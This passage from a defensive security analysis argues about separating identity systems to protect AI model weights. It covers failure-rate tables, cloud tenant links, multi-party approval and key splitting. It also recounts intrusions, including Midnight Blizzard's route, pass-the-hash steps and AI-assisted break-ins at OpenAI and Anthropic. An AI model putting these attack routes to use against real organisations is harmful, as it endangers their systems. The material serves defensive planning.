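| Software updates | Send a malicious update to the directory or to the machines that hold the weights | Enclave staff who check and sign every update themselves |

Signing keys here include those that sign digital certificates, which many systems use to identify machines and people. The enclave would therefore need its own public key infrastructure (PKI), the certificate authorities and procedures that issue, check and revoke certificates. If the enclave accepted certificates from the corporate authority, whoever ran that authority could issue one in an engineer's name, and the separate directory would not prevent it.

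Companies will probably want to share workstations between the two systems more than any other component, because employees dislike carrying two laptops. The usual solution is a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer used only for sensitive administration. It has no email or general web browsing, the two most common ways malware gets in. It protects the enclave only if the corporate tools that install software on every other laptop, and any shared backup or monitoring tools, have no rights over it.

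Software updates are easier to forget, but whoever supplies a directory's next version can change how it checks logins. Most companies will still buy their directory software from a vendor, so they can't be completely independent. Enclave staff can at least test each release and wait before installing it, though a long wait leaves known flaws unpatched.

This design still allows outgoing logs and a personnel feed that can only disable accounts, the two links discussed earlier. An attacker on the corporate side could use that feed to lock the engineers out, which would be a nuisance, but not to get in.

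### How much the risk falls

The table illustrates how much the design matters, using assumed failure rates because nobody has published real ones for identity systems at AI companies. Suppose that in any one year there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker gains enough control of the corporate system to log in as anyone, and a 2 percent chance of the same in the second system. The last column assumes that these chances stay the same every year.

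| What the enclave accepts | Calculation | Chance of a break-in per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate login only | Assumed | 5% | 23% |
| Either login | 1 − (0.95 × 0.98) | 6.9% | 30% |
| Second login only | Assumed | 2% | 10% |
| Both logins together, failing independently | 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Both logins together, with a shared cause that defeats both in 0.5% of years | 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.001) | 0.6% | 3% |

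A company that accepts either login for access to the weights is worse off than if it had never built the second system. This can easily happen by accident, for example when somebody keeps the corporate login as a fallback for emergencies, or when one storage service inside the enclave still accepts everyday accounts.

Accepting only the second login cuts the risk from 5 percent to 2 percent. That entire reduction assumes the second system is harder to break into, so it disappears if the company runs that system badly.

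Requiring both logins reduces the risk far more, at least on paper. For instance, the corporate login might open the gateway to the enclave's network, and the enclave login might open the machines behind it. If the two fail independently, the risk falls to a fiftieth of what it was with the corporate login alone.

The shared cause of failure, such as a flaw in a product that both systems use or an administrator with rights over both, cancels much of that gain. At 0.5 percent a year, it accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. (The total still rounds to 0.6 percent if the 5 and 2 percent already include the shared cause.) Once a company requires both logins, hardening either one further reduces the risk very little. Halving the second system's chance of failure would lower the total only from 0.60 to 0.55 percent, whereas halving the shared cause would lower it to 0.35 percent.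 The value of a second identity system depends on how the company combines it with the corporate one and on what the two share.

Even two systems with no common parts would not fail entirely independently, because the same attackers would target both. Suppose a state seriously attacks the company in one year out of ten. In such a year, the corporate system has a 32 percent chance of being compromised and the second system 11 percent. In other years, the chances are 2 and 1 percent. The long-run averages are still 5 and 2 percent, but the chance that both are compromised in the same year is now nearly 0.4 percent, almost four times the 0.1 percent expected if they failed independently.

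The calculation also understates the risk from a patient attacker. It assumes that an attacker must breach both systems within the same year, but a state's hackers may already have been inside the corporate system for a long time without anyone noticing. If so, they only need to breach the second system, and the yearly risk is back to 2 percent or more. Against this kind of attacker, the second system's ability to withstand attack on its own matters more than the low probability obtained by multiplying the two risks.

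Requiring both logins means that a failure of either system locks people out. If each system is down for nine hours a year, staff could lose access for up to 18 hours. The figures also cover only impersonation, not a dishonest engineer who passes both checks with genuine credentials.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In two recent cases, outsiders got into AI companies through logins and connected software. Neither case directly tests identity separation, but both are relevant to it.

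rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe the break-in that the three of them, researchers at the security firm Hacktron, carried out on July 25, 2026 and made public in September. They began with a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, which another company hosts. Visitors could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a weakness in that login let the researchers move from the forum to the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. The employees' accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already had permission to work with the company's internal code. The researchers used one of them to propose a harmless change there as proof, then stopped. The whole project took less than 72 hours, and Anthropic's Claude models helped.

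OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and later paid a $6,500 reward. Commenting on the award, OpenAI said that its bug bounty program explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the reward was for the finding on OpenAI's side, not for what the researchers had done to the forum.

The case supports the argument about connections. A shared login turned a help forum, one of the least important systems a company has, into a route to internal code. The case also shows that an attacker may not need to log in to the final target, because a tool such as Codex can have standing permission to act there for its user. An enclave with its own accounts would have rejected the forum's login, but it would also need to block connected tools.

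The researchers gained the ability to propose changes to OpenAI's code. If a weight enclave runs code from the same repository, an attacker who gets a malicious change past review may not need an enclave account. Even with separate logins, the weights would then be only as secure as the review of that code.

The researchers did not show that they could reach model weights, and OpenAI has said that its main repository does not contain any. They stopped after the proposed change, so nobody learned what else they could have reached with the same accounts. The weak login was also for OpenAI's products, so the case is little evidence of how well OpenAI defends the system that authenticates its workforce.

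Observers disagree about the lesson, and their views favor different designs. Trent argues that a competent security program should have routinely dealt with both weaknesses. That favors a single, better-run system, and OpenAI did close its side of the route within a day, before the forum's supplier had a patch ready. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, quotes a more pessimistic view from Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security firm Gray Swan. Fredrikson does not think OpenAI had been careless, and says that if this could happen to OpenAI, it could happen to anyone, now that the necessary tools cost $200 a month. If he is right, a company should expect its large, well-connected systems to fail occasionally, and should make the weights inaccessible from them.

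The other case came to light in October. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The agents then tried business software that Anthropic buys from other vendors, and Cathedral says they found a way in within 12 hours. They reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Chowdhary (2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

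Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the company had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The two companies still dispute how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

Anthropic has not said what stood between the business systems and the weights, so it is unclear whether separation kept the weights untouched. The barrier could have been a separate login, an isolated network or a physical limit on outgoing data. Cathedral may also have lacked the time to reach the weights or not tried, since Anthropic shut off the access the same day and Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Nor did anyone report that Cathedral had taken control of Anthropic's identity provider, which is the event a second identity system is meant to survive.

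An older break-in at OpenAI is similarly ambiguous. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that an intruder took details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems that held the GPT code and user data. Any of several barriers could explain that outcome.

The Cathedral case is better evidence of how hard the corporate side is to defend. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the Washington Post. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he called the risk from connected third-party applications a general problem, though one that Anthropic could have managed better. A sales department needs such applications, but an enclave that serves a few dozen people can do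 without them.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cutting off an intruder the same day is a respectable result when the target is personnel records. That would be far too slow for weights, which an intruder can copy out in minutes unless the company limits outgoing data.

### Whether a small system would be worse run

The worry that a company lacks the experts to run two identity systems is most serious if the second one is custom-made. A commercial identity provider has a large engineering team and thousands of customers who run into its faults, and a custom system for 80 people lacks both. If that system's chance of failure is 8 percent a year, a company that accepts only the second login spends a lot of money and makes its weights easier to steal.

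Advocates can answer that a separate identity system need not be built from scratch. The company can install a standard directory product inside the enclave, turn off most of its features and connect it to almost nothing. This avoids writing new login software, which few companies do well. If the corporate side runs the same product, however, an attacker who finds a new flaw in it could break into both systems. Using a different product removes that shared risk but requires people who know it, and a company that struggles to staff one identity team may not find them. For most companies the familiar product is probably safer, because poor maintenance is a more common danger than a flaw known only to the attacker. A company that expects a state to attack it has more reason to hire people who know a second product.

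A stronger answer is to require both logins. Suppose attackers defeat a poor second system in one year out of five. If the enclave also requires the corporate login, which has a yearly risk of 5 percent, and the two fail independently, the combined yearly risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. That is ten times the risk with a good second system, but a fifth of the risk with the corporate login alone. Even a bad second system does not make it easier for attackers to get in as long as the corporate check stays in place.

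The extra work of a second system could make customer data, source code and everything else behind the corporate login less safe. If it takes up the company's best identity engineers and the corporate system's yearly risk rises from 5 to 8 percent, the weights would still be well protected, with a combined risk of 0.16 percent, but everything that relies on the corporate system alone would face the higher risk.

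Poor upkeep can also make the two systems less separate. Overworked administrators are likely to look for shortcuts, such as managing the enclave's machines with the corporate tools or accepting the corporate login when the enclave's own login breaks. The first shortcut creates a shared cause, and the second moves the company to the 6.9 percent row of the table. The company therefore needs to test regularly that a corporate account alone cannot open anything in the enclave. With so few accounts and machines to check, a small team could run that test every week.

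## The middle position: dedicated cloud tenants and cloud-only administrator accounts

Instead of running a second directory itself, a company can open another tenant with its existing cloud vendor and create the weight enclave's accounts there. The vendor patches the servers and keeps the login service up, which removes much of the staffing problem of a self-run directory. But the corporate and enclave accounts are then on the same vendor's platform, where administrators can easily link the two tenants again.

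### What a tenant boundary separates

Each tenant in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, has its own users, administrator roles, login policies, applications and logs. The most powerful administrator of the corporate tenant starts with no rights in another tenant. According to Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants*, people in one tenant can't list what another contains.

The separation covers software as well as people. A backup program, for example, may need permission to read every employee's files, and an administrator grants it by "consenting" on the tenant's behalf. That consent applies only in that tenant. If the corporate IT team approves a badly made scheduling tool for the whole company, the tool gains no permissions in the enclave's tenant.

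Microsoft advises most customers to stay with a single tenant, because dividing up administration within one tenant takes less upkeep than running several. Its guidance on critical business systems (Microsoft, 2026) makes an exception for companies that have applied every available control to their main tenant and still cannot accept the damage a break-in there would do to certain systems. Model weights are among the strongest candidates for this exception.

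Microsoft suggests separate accounts and separate devices for the strongest isolation. The inference engineer from the earlier example would carry a second laptop and use a second account, which would work only with a phishing-resistant login and from approved network addresses. She would lose the account automatically if she changed roles.

An Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer usually spreads its work over many accounts, which belong to one organization under a "management account". When the management account creates another account, AWS by default adds a role there that gives the management account full control. A separate account therefore protects the weights from people in neighboring accounts but not from whoever runs the organization. The nearest equivalent of a dedicated tenant on AWS is a second organization with its own management account and users. In Google Cloud, each organization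 belongs to one user directory, whose "super administrators" can give themselves control of the organization, so a second organization needs a second directory. Companies often connect both clouds to their corporate identity provider, but doing so for the enclave would cancel most of the benefit of separating it.

### Links that cross the boundary

Guest access is probably the easiest way to lose the separation. For example, if an administrator of the enclave's tenant invites an engineer's corporate account as a guest, the corporate tenant checks her password and security key when she logs in, and the enclave's tenant accepts the result. The enclave is then trusting corporate accounts, which is the wrong direction of trust. Microsoft warns that a second tenant with guests isolates resources but not identities. To isolate both, a company has to turn off all collaboration between the tenants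 and use only local accounts.

The enclave's tenant can either trust the corporate tenant's report that a guest has passed MFA on a healthy device or require its own second factor. Requiring its own factor gives partial protection, because an attacker who controls the corporate tenant could fake the report but would still lack that factor. Local accounts are safer, because corporate administrators have no control over them.

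A newer kind of link concerns administrators. *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (Dadzie, 2026) describes a tool for companies with many tenants, in which one "governing" tenant manages the others. The company assigns groups in the governing tenant to administrator roles in the governed tenants, where the groups' members need no accounts. If the enclave is a governed tenant, anyone who can add a member to the right group can therefore create an administrator for it. Tenants created with this tool have the link from the start. This is sensible for dozens of test tenants, but if an AI company created its enclave tenant this way, with the corporate tenant governing, the two would never be separate.

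Some organizations keep all their administrators in a third, isolated tenant, as Microsoft (2026) notes in its guidance on collaborating tenants. This avoids depending on the corporate tenant, but the third tenant needs as much protection as the enclave.

Shared billing is a weaker connection between the tenants because it doesn't let anyone log in. But Dadzie points out that a company can use it to prove ownership and help recover a tenant whose administrators have lost access. An attacker who controls the corporate billing account might try to take over the tenant the same way.

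These are all ordinary features that make using several tenants bearable. Microsoft's *Zero trust configuration for multitenant defense organizations* recommends some of them even to military customers, including guest access and Azure Lighthouse, a tool for managing cloud resources across tenants. An administrator who follows Microsoft's usual advice may well reconnect tenants that the company meant to keep separate.

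### Why administrator accounts should exist only in the cloud

Many companies still run an older directory on their own servers, and software regularly copies its users and groups to the cloud. An attacker who takes over that directory can use this synchronization to gain access to the cloud without attacking the cloud service. For example, if a synchronized group has administrator rights over the company's cloud machines, the attacker can add an account to the group. The account gets those rights at the next synchronization, which in Microsoft's standard software runs every 30 minutes. Microsoft warns that attackers can also use synchronization to change the credentials of privileged users.

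A cloud-only account breaks this chain, because there is no on-premises original to alter. Microsoft wants all administrators of its cloud services to have such accounts and to use them only from workstations that their company manages through the cloud. Synchronized accounts should have no more rights than an ordinary user, including any they inherit through nested groups. Microsoft's *Use cloud-only privileged accounts* rates the work this change requires of IT staff as medium and its effect on administrators as low.

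A company needs both cloud-only administrator accounts and a dedicated tenant because they protect against different attacks. Cloud-only accounts in the corporate tenant protect the enclave's administrators from a break-in at the on-premises directory, but not from one at the tenant itself. A dedicated tenant protects the enclave from a takeover of the corporate tenant, but if it imports its users from the on-premises directory, an attacker there can reach both tenants. Microsoft (2026) describes this second danger in its guidance on hybrid identity, and adds that tenants can also end up relying on the same devices to prove that a login is safe. With only about 80 users in the enclave, the company can avoid importing any of them.

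### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

Microsoft has itself suffered a break-in through a forgotten tenant. On January 12, 2024, its security team detected an attack on its corporate email by Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) reconstructs the route:

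1. The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts. It made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so that they looked like ordinary traffic. One password worked, on an account without MFA in an old test tenant.
2. From there the group took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created more applications of its own, plus a new user account, which it used to consent to those applications in the corporate environment.
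4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes, and went after employees' email.

In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen email to reach some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft had found no evidence that the systems it hosts for customers had been compromised.

Somebody had once given the test application rights in the corporate environment, and those rights remained after whatever test they were for had ended, so the attackers did not have to break the separation between tenants. Under the clean source principle, Microsoft's corporate email had been only as secure as the neglected test tenant ever since those rights were granted.

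Microsoft says its current policies would have required MFA on such a tenant, which would probably have stopped the first step. But MFA would not have removed the application's rights. An application logs in with its own secret or certificate, not a security key, so an attacker who got into the test tenant another way could still have reached the same mailboxes.

This case is a good reason to keep model weights out of the corporate tenant, since even Microsoft lost track of what had access to its own. But a company with more tenants is also more likely to lose track of one. An enclave tenant that had never accepted an outside application would have withstood this particular attack.

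### What Microsoft has done about its tenants

One objective of the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's company-wide security program, is to stop attackers from moving between tenants. Much of the early work was eliminating inactive tenants. The total was 5.75 million in Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) and 6.3 million in its April 2025 report. By November 2025, Microsoft had retired another 560,000, bringing the total to nearly 6.9 million. Microsoft has also built a separate group of tenants, with strict access controls, for testing and demonstrations.

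Microsoft has also been removing credentials that an attacker could use to cross from one tenant or environment to another, which is closer to what went wrong in 2024. It measured this isolation at about 94 percent in April 2025, about 98 percent that November and 98.7 percent in its latest report, from July 2026. A related effort to cut back highly privileged applications was 78 percent complete in November 2025. Across the whole initiative, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

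These are Microsoft's own figures, and a percentage is an awkward measure of this kind of risk. If a company had 100,000 such credentials, the remaining 1.3 percent would be 1,300 possible crossings, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one application. An AI company with a single enclave tenant has a much easier job, because the tenant should have no crossings at all and one person can read its full list of guests and applications in an afternoon.

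Finding forgotten tenants elsewhere in the company is harder. The governance tool that Dadzie describes looks for traces such as guest logins, shared applications and shared billing, but he cautions that the result is not a definitive inventory. An incomplete inventory matters less for the enclave than it did for Microsoft's email, provided that no other tenant has rights in the enclave.

### Whether a dedicated tenant is enough at SL3

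The criminal syndicates and insiders that SL3 covers are much more likely to steal an employee's session, deceive the help desk or bribe someone than to break the vendor's platform. A closed tenant with local accounts keeps the weights out of reach even if these attackers take over the whole corporate tenant. A company that could not staff its own directory can still run one. It has to maintain a second set of policies, though drift detection works in both tenants. Microsoft's *Best practices for all isolation architectures* suggests giving each isolated tenant distinctive branding so that administrators don't make changes in the wrong one.

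The main difficulty is that a dedicated tenant still runs on a shared cloud service, which may not satisfy RAND's rule on dedicated devices. Microsoft separates customers by "logical" isolation, in which software on a shared platform checks whether each user may enter a tenant and what they may do there. A strict assessor could reject this, but a more lenient one could accept it if the company kept the weights' decryption keys in its own hardware, reasoning that a forged login alone would then not be enough to read the weights.

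SL3 also requires two independent layers, and the corporate and enclave tenants may not count as two. An attacker who took over a corporate administrator's account would not get into the enclave tenant, but a serious flaw in Entra ID could open both. A physical limit on outgoing data is a better second layer. The company would also have to monitor the connection to the vendor's login service, because it gives an otherwise isolated network a route to the internet, which an intruder could try to use to send data out.

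On balance, a dedicated tenant looks sufficient for the identity part of SL3, as long as it has no guests, synchronized accounts or outside applications, and as long as the second layer does not depend on the vendor.

### Whether it is enough at SL4

SL4 is meant to protect against attackers like Midnight Blizzard. Supporters of the dedicated tenant can fairly reply that in 2024 the group got in through a weak password and a forgotten application, which a well-kept enclave tenant would not have. They can also argue that Microsoft protects its signing keys better than most AI companies could. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID logins to confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's memory from the machine's operators. A state might find it much easier to break into a directory run by a small, overworked team.

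However, a state can also spend years trying to compromise the vendor, and success would give it access to a great many customers, including both of the AI company's tenants. The vendor is then the shared cause from the earlier calculation, and hardening the enclave tenant's settings does not protect against a compromise of the vendor.

The tenant and everything that accepts its logins count as only one of RAND's four independent layers, so the other three have to hold even if the vendor authenticates an impostor. A company could build all three from physical measures, but the vendor's authentication would then be the only way to tell an authorized engineer from someone using her name. At SL4 it would be safer to add at least one identity check that uses keys the vendor can neither issue nor replace.

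## Requiring independent identity checks only for approvals

Under the narrowest of the four positions, engineers would keep using the corporate login for their daily work, including running jobs on the weights. But the enclave would not copy or export the weights until several people had approved, and it would verify their identities without relying on the corporate identity provider.

The main attraction of this approach is that it adds little expense or work. Fifty engineers might log in hundreds of times a day, while a company may need to move a full set of weights only a few times a month. Checking identity separately for only those requests means enrolling perhaps five people instead of 80, and nobody has to carry a second laptop for ordinary work.

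### How one provider can supply every approval

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve an action before it runs. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among its more than 100 security controls. RAND includes a stricter version in SL3. Each time someone wants to copy the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, several people must approve, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. Their approval covers only a fixed number of copies.

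The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar control, called dual authorization. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian with the highest internal clearance. The company interviews candidates for that clearance and their references, and rescreens those who hold it every 13 months. The draft says a second approver is particularly important because private companies have limited ability to vet their staff against sophisticated adversaries.

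These rules protect well against one dishonest employee, but they have the same weakness as two-person review of the identity provider's settings. If an inference engineer's manager and the chief information security officer must both approve her request through corporate SSO, an attacker who controls the provider can log in as each of them and approve it. Requiring five approvers would hardly help, because the attacker could forge the other logins the same way.

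As with ordinary logins, neither RAND nor the SL5 draft specifies which identity system should verify the approvers. The draft lets companies enforce dual authorization through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". A workflow is software that counts approvals, so it is only as reliable as the logins behind them. With split knowledge, each person instead holds only part of a secret key, and a forged login does not supply the missing parts.

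### Verifying approvers outside the corporate login

The simplest remedy is to enrol the approvers in a second identity service, such as a small separate tenant, and have the approval page accept only logins from that service. The precautions for a separate tenant still apply, but only to the approvers' five accounts. The service's administrators could impersonate all five approvers, so they should not be the people who run the corporate provider.

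A company can avoid depending on any login service by registering the approvers' hardware keys directly with the system that guards the weights, here called the export gate. It would work as follows:

1. Enclave staff record the public key of each approver's hardware key in the gate, with the approver present.
2. The engineer files a request that names the model, the number of copies, the destination and an expiry time.
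3. The gate sends the exact request to the approvers. Those who agree sign it with their hardware keys.
4. The gate checks the signatures against its own list and confirms that enough different people have signed, not counting the engineer. It then carries out that one operation and nothing else.

An attacker who controls the corporate provider can file a request in the engineer's name but cannot produce the signatures needed to approve it. They would have to add their own key to the gate's list, so any change to the list should require as many signatures as an export. The people who maintain the gate's software could still alter it to skip the signature check.

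Splitting the decryption key protects stored weights even from attackers who can alter the approval gate's software, as long as the gate itself doesn't hold the key. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key among n custodians so that any k of them can unlock the file together.

### A worked example with five custodians

The usual way to split a key is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a 3-of-5 split, the method relies on the fact that determining a parabola takes at least three points.

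Take a toy key, the number 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, so that numbers wrap around after 10 as hours do on a clock. The company picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11).

The five custodians receive the values of f(1) to f(5), which are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The key is f(0). Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover it with a standard formula:

f(0) = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26, which equals 7 modulo 11.

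Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers. If only custodians 1 and 2 collude, they can work out only that f(0) = −27 + f(3). Since f(3) could be any number from 0 to 10, and each gives a different key, they learn nothing about the key. Real keys are typically 256 bits long, which is too long to guess.

The choice of k and n balances the risk of theft against the risk of loss. The table assumes each custodian has a 5 percent chance per year of losing their share and a 2 percent chance of an attacker obtaining it through bribery, threats or theft. It also assumes that these events are independent and that nobody replaces a lost share during the year.

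| Shares needed | Chance per year that too few shares remain | Chance per year that an attacker gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

The 3-of-5 rule protects better against both theft and lockout than 2-of-2 or 2-of-3. A 3-of-3 rule, which requires every custodian, is safer against theft but would lock the company out about one year in seven.

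The International Association for Cryptologic Research locked itself out this way in 2025. It had split the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three parts to count the votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association then decided to require only two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

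A company can reduce the risk further by replacing lost shares promptly, since any three custodians can create a new set. This matters most at SL5, where RAND rules out any backup method of recovering a lost key, even if the data are lost forever. With a 3-of-5 split, if two custodians lose their shares, the other three can still recover the key without a backup method.

A custodian who leaves may have kept a copy of their share, and three former custodians with shares from the same set could still rebuild the key. Giving their successors new shares of the old key does not prevent this. The company has to create a new key, encrypt the weights again with it and destroy the copies encrypted with the old key.

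The low figures also depend on storing the shares separately. If all five custodians store their shares in the corporate password manager, one break-in could expose the whole key. The machine that combines the shares is another weak point, because it briefly holds the complete key. Some systems avoid this by having each custodian's device perform part of the decryption, as the association's voting software did.

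### How independent AWS's approvers are

AWS launched a commercial version of multi-party approval for its protected backup vaults (AWS, 2025). The customer appoints a team of 3 to 20 approvers and sets a threshold of at least two (AWS, *Multi-party approval*, 2025). When someone attempts a protected operation, AWS holds it, emails the team and runs it automatically once enough approvers agree. A request expires after 24 hours, and not responding counts as a rejection. The requester still needs the usual permissions. An administrator cannot replace the team alone, because changes to it need the team's own approval.

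The approvers' logins are less well protected. Approvers log in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, and during setup AWS connects the approval system to the customer's existing Identity Center. AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* warns that an Identity Center administrator could bypass the approvals by changing approvers' passwords and assuming their identities, so it strongly recommends an external identity provider. That provider only has to be outside Identity Center, however. If the customer connects its corporate provider, the corporate administrators could impersonate approvers instead.

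In February 2026, AWS added a second check. To vote, an approver must now enter a six-digit code that AWS emails to their registered address, within 10 minutes and in at most three attempts. AWS (2026) says this prevents Identity Center administrators from impersonating approvers by resetting their credentials. But if staff open their email through corporate SSO, an attacker who controls the corporate identity provider can read the codes.

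AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* comes much closer to independence, recommending as a best practice that customers keep the approval team for backup vaults in a second AWS organization with its own Identity Center. Someone who controls the corporate provider might then be able to read the emailed codes but could not log in as an approver. A company that followed both pieces of advice could lose this benefit by connecting its corporate provider to the second organization. To follow both safely, it would need a separate provider for the approvers, and preferably separate mailboxes. AWS's claim that approval-based recovery works even when a customer's AWS account is compromised also depends on the approvers having a separate provider.

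The feature also covers too few operations to control all copying of weights. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists protected operations in only two services, backup and payment cryptography, so reading a file from ordinary cloud storage is not covered. An AI company could use the feature to control access to backup copies of its weights, but not to the copies its clusters use every day. In payment cryptography, the feature covers importing a root certificate, so that no one person can change the trust root. An export gate likewise needs to prevent any one person from changing its list of approvers' keys.

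### Routine access and tired approvers

People cannot approve every use of the weights. If machines in a serving cluster load them 1,000 times a day, requiring three approvals per load would mean 3,000 decisions a day. The practical place for the check is the enclave's boundary. Software automatically loads weights onto machines inside, and people approve anything that leaves. RAND's fixed number of copies helps with large moves, because the approvers can allow 40 copies for a new data center in one decision. Inside the boundary, the corporate login still determines who can run the model or work on it, so an impostor could do both without any approval.

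Approvers also pay more attention when requests are rare. An approver who sees three requests a month can phone the engineer about each one, but at 30 a day would probably start approving them by habit.

A large pool of approvers can make this worse. Suppose each approver independently has an even chance of missing a bad request. If the company names three people and all must agree, the request passes one time in eight. If any three of five are enough, it passes half the time, because only three of the five need to miss it. AWS's system runs the operation as soon as enough people approve, and does not email the team about the result. For weights, it would be better to wait a day after the last necessary approval and let any of the five block the request. If all five looked at it, a bad request would then pass only about 3 percent of the time.

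Approvers can also be misled about what they are approving. AWS shows them who made the request, when and from which account, the name of the operation and the requester's comments. An attacker can write "copy for the new Ohio cluster" in the comments while sending the weights somewhere else. The export gate should therefore generate the description from the operation itself, including the verified identity of the receiving machine. Most security keys have no screen, so malware on an approver's laptop could display one request and have the key sign another. A signing device with its own display, or a privileged access workstation, makes this much harder.

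### Emergencies

In its commentary on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of delay when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. AWS advises against using its approval system for operations that cannot wait. NIST also suggests rotating authorization duties among staff to make collusion harder.

Most urgent actions involving model weights restrict access: cutting a network link, disabling an account or shutting down a machine. One person should be able to do any of these alone. The loss of a data center is harder to handle, because the company may want to start the model elsewhere within hours. It can prepare by storing an encrypted copy at a second site and choosing custodians in different time zones, so that three of them can release the key quickly. RAND expects a company at SL5 to accept an outage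 rather than break its security rules to end one.

### Copying weights without a request

The most serious weakness of this position is that an attacker may not need to request an export. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass multi-party authorization for security-relevant code, whether through a "force submit" option, by opening files directly or by exploiting a known flaw. Exports need the same protection. If daily logins still go through corporate SSO, an attacker who controls the identity provider can log in as an administrator of the enclave's machines and read the weights from disk or memory. Splitting the key does not prevent this, because a machine that runs the model needs the weights in usable form. Researchers' tools may also offer a route, since RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives full access to the weights.

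The approvals therefore need to be backed by controls that apply no matter who is logged in. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so an impostor could not just type a command to copy the file. They also require staff to use encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the enclave's physical limit on outgoing data. A company could split the key to those disks among five custodians so that no one could decrypt a stolen disk without three of them. Anthropic likewise combines two-party authorization with limits on outgoing bandwidth, which it described in 2025 as preliminary.

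Independent approvals could protect against bulk theft about as well as a full second identity system, with much less work, if there is also a physical limit that no one can change through the corporate login. Without that limit, the approvals mainly stop people who have no administrator access to the enclave's machines.

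## Does the retirement of Microsoft's red forest count against separation?

Critics of a second identity system can cite Microsoft's retirement of the red forest, a separate directory for an organization's most powerful administrator accounts. Microsoft recommended this design to large customers for years but withdrew the advice in 2020, saying that such projects often did more harm than good. If the company that makes the directory software stopped recommending a separate directory, an AI company needs a good reason to build one.

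### The attack it was meant to stop

A forest is a complete installation of Active Directory, with its own accounts, servers and administrators. The red forest, formally the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), grew out of Microsoft's work on an attack known as pass-the-hash. When someone logs in to a Windows computer, the computer may keep a scrambled form of the password, or "hash", in memory. Older Windows login methods accept the hash in place of the password. Security Boulevard's *Red Forest, or Well-Managed Active Directory* (2019) describes how an attacker can exploit this:

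1. The attacker takes over an employee's computer, for example through a phishing email.
2. The attacker causes a fault on it that only an administrator can fix.
3. An administrator logs in to fix the fault and leaves a hash in the computer's memory.
4. The attacker copies the hash and uses it to connect to other machines as the administrator.

If that administrator can control the whole directory, so can the attacker. MFA does not help much, because the attacker steals what the computer stores after a successful login.

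Microsoft published guidance on the problem in 2012 and expanded it in 2014, according to Darren Mar-Elia, a strategist at Semperis, which sells security products for Active Directory. The second version introduced administrative tiers and privileged access workstations. The red forest went further by moving the Tier 0 accounts out of the forest where an attacker was likely to be.

### An administrator's login, step by step

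*Implement ESAE forests*, a Microsoft training unit, describes a production forest that holds ordinary employees' accounts and the company's everyday servers, and a red forest that holds only administrator accounts, their groups and their workstations. The red forest runs no other applications, and its servers sit on isolated networks with no internet connection. The production forest accepts accounts from the red forest, but not the other way round.

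Suppose an administrator needs to change a setting on one of the production forest's directory servers:

1. She logs in to a privileged access workstation with her red forest account, and a red forest server checks her credentials.
2. She connects to the production server. Because of the one-way trust, the production forest accepts the red forest's confirmation of who she is.
3. The production forest checks whether her account may log in to that particular machine. This feature, selective authentication, lets the company limit red forest accounts to a short list of machines.
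4. The production forest finds her account in one of its administrator groups and lets her make the change.

She is an ordinary user in the red forest, so a thief who stole her credentials on the production side could do great damage there but could not use them to take over the red forest.

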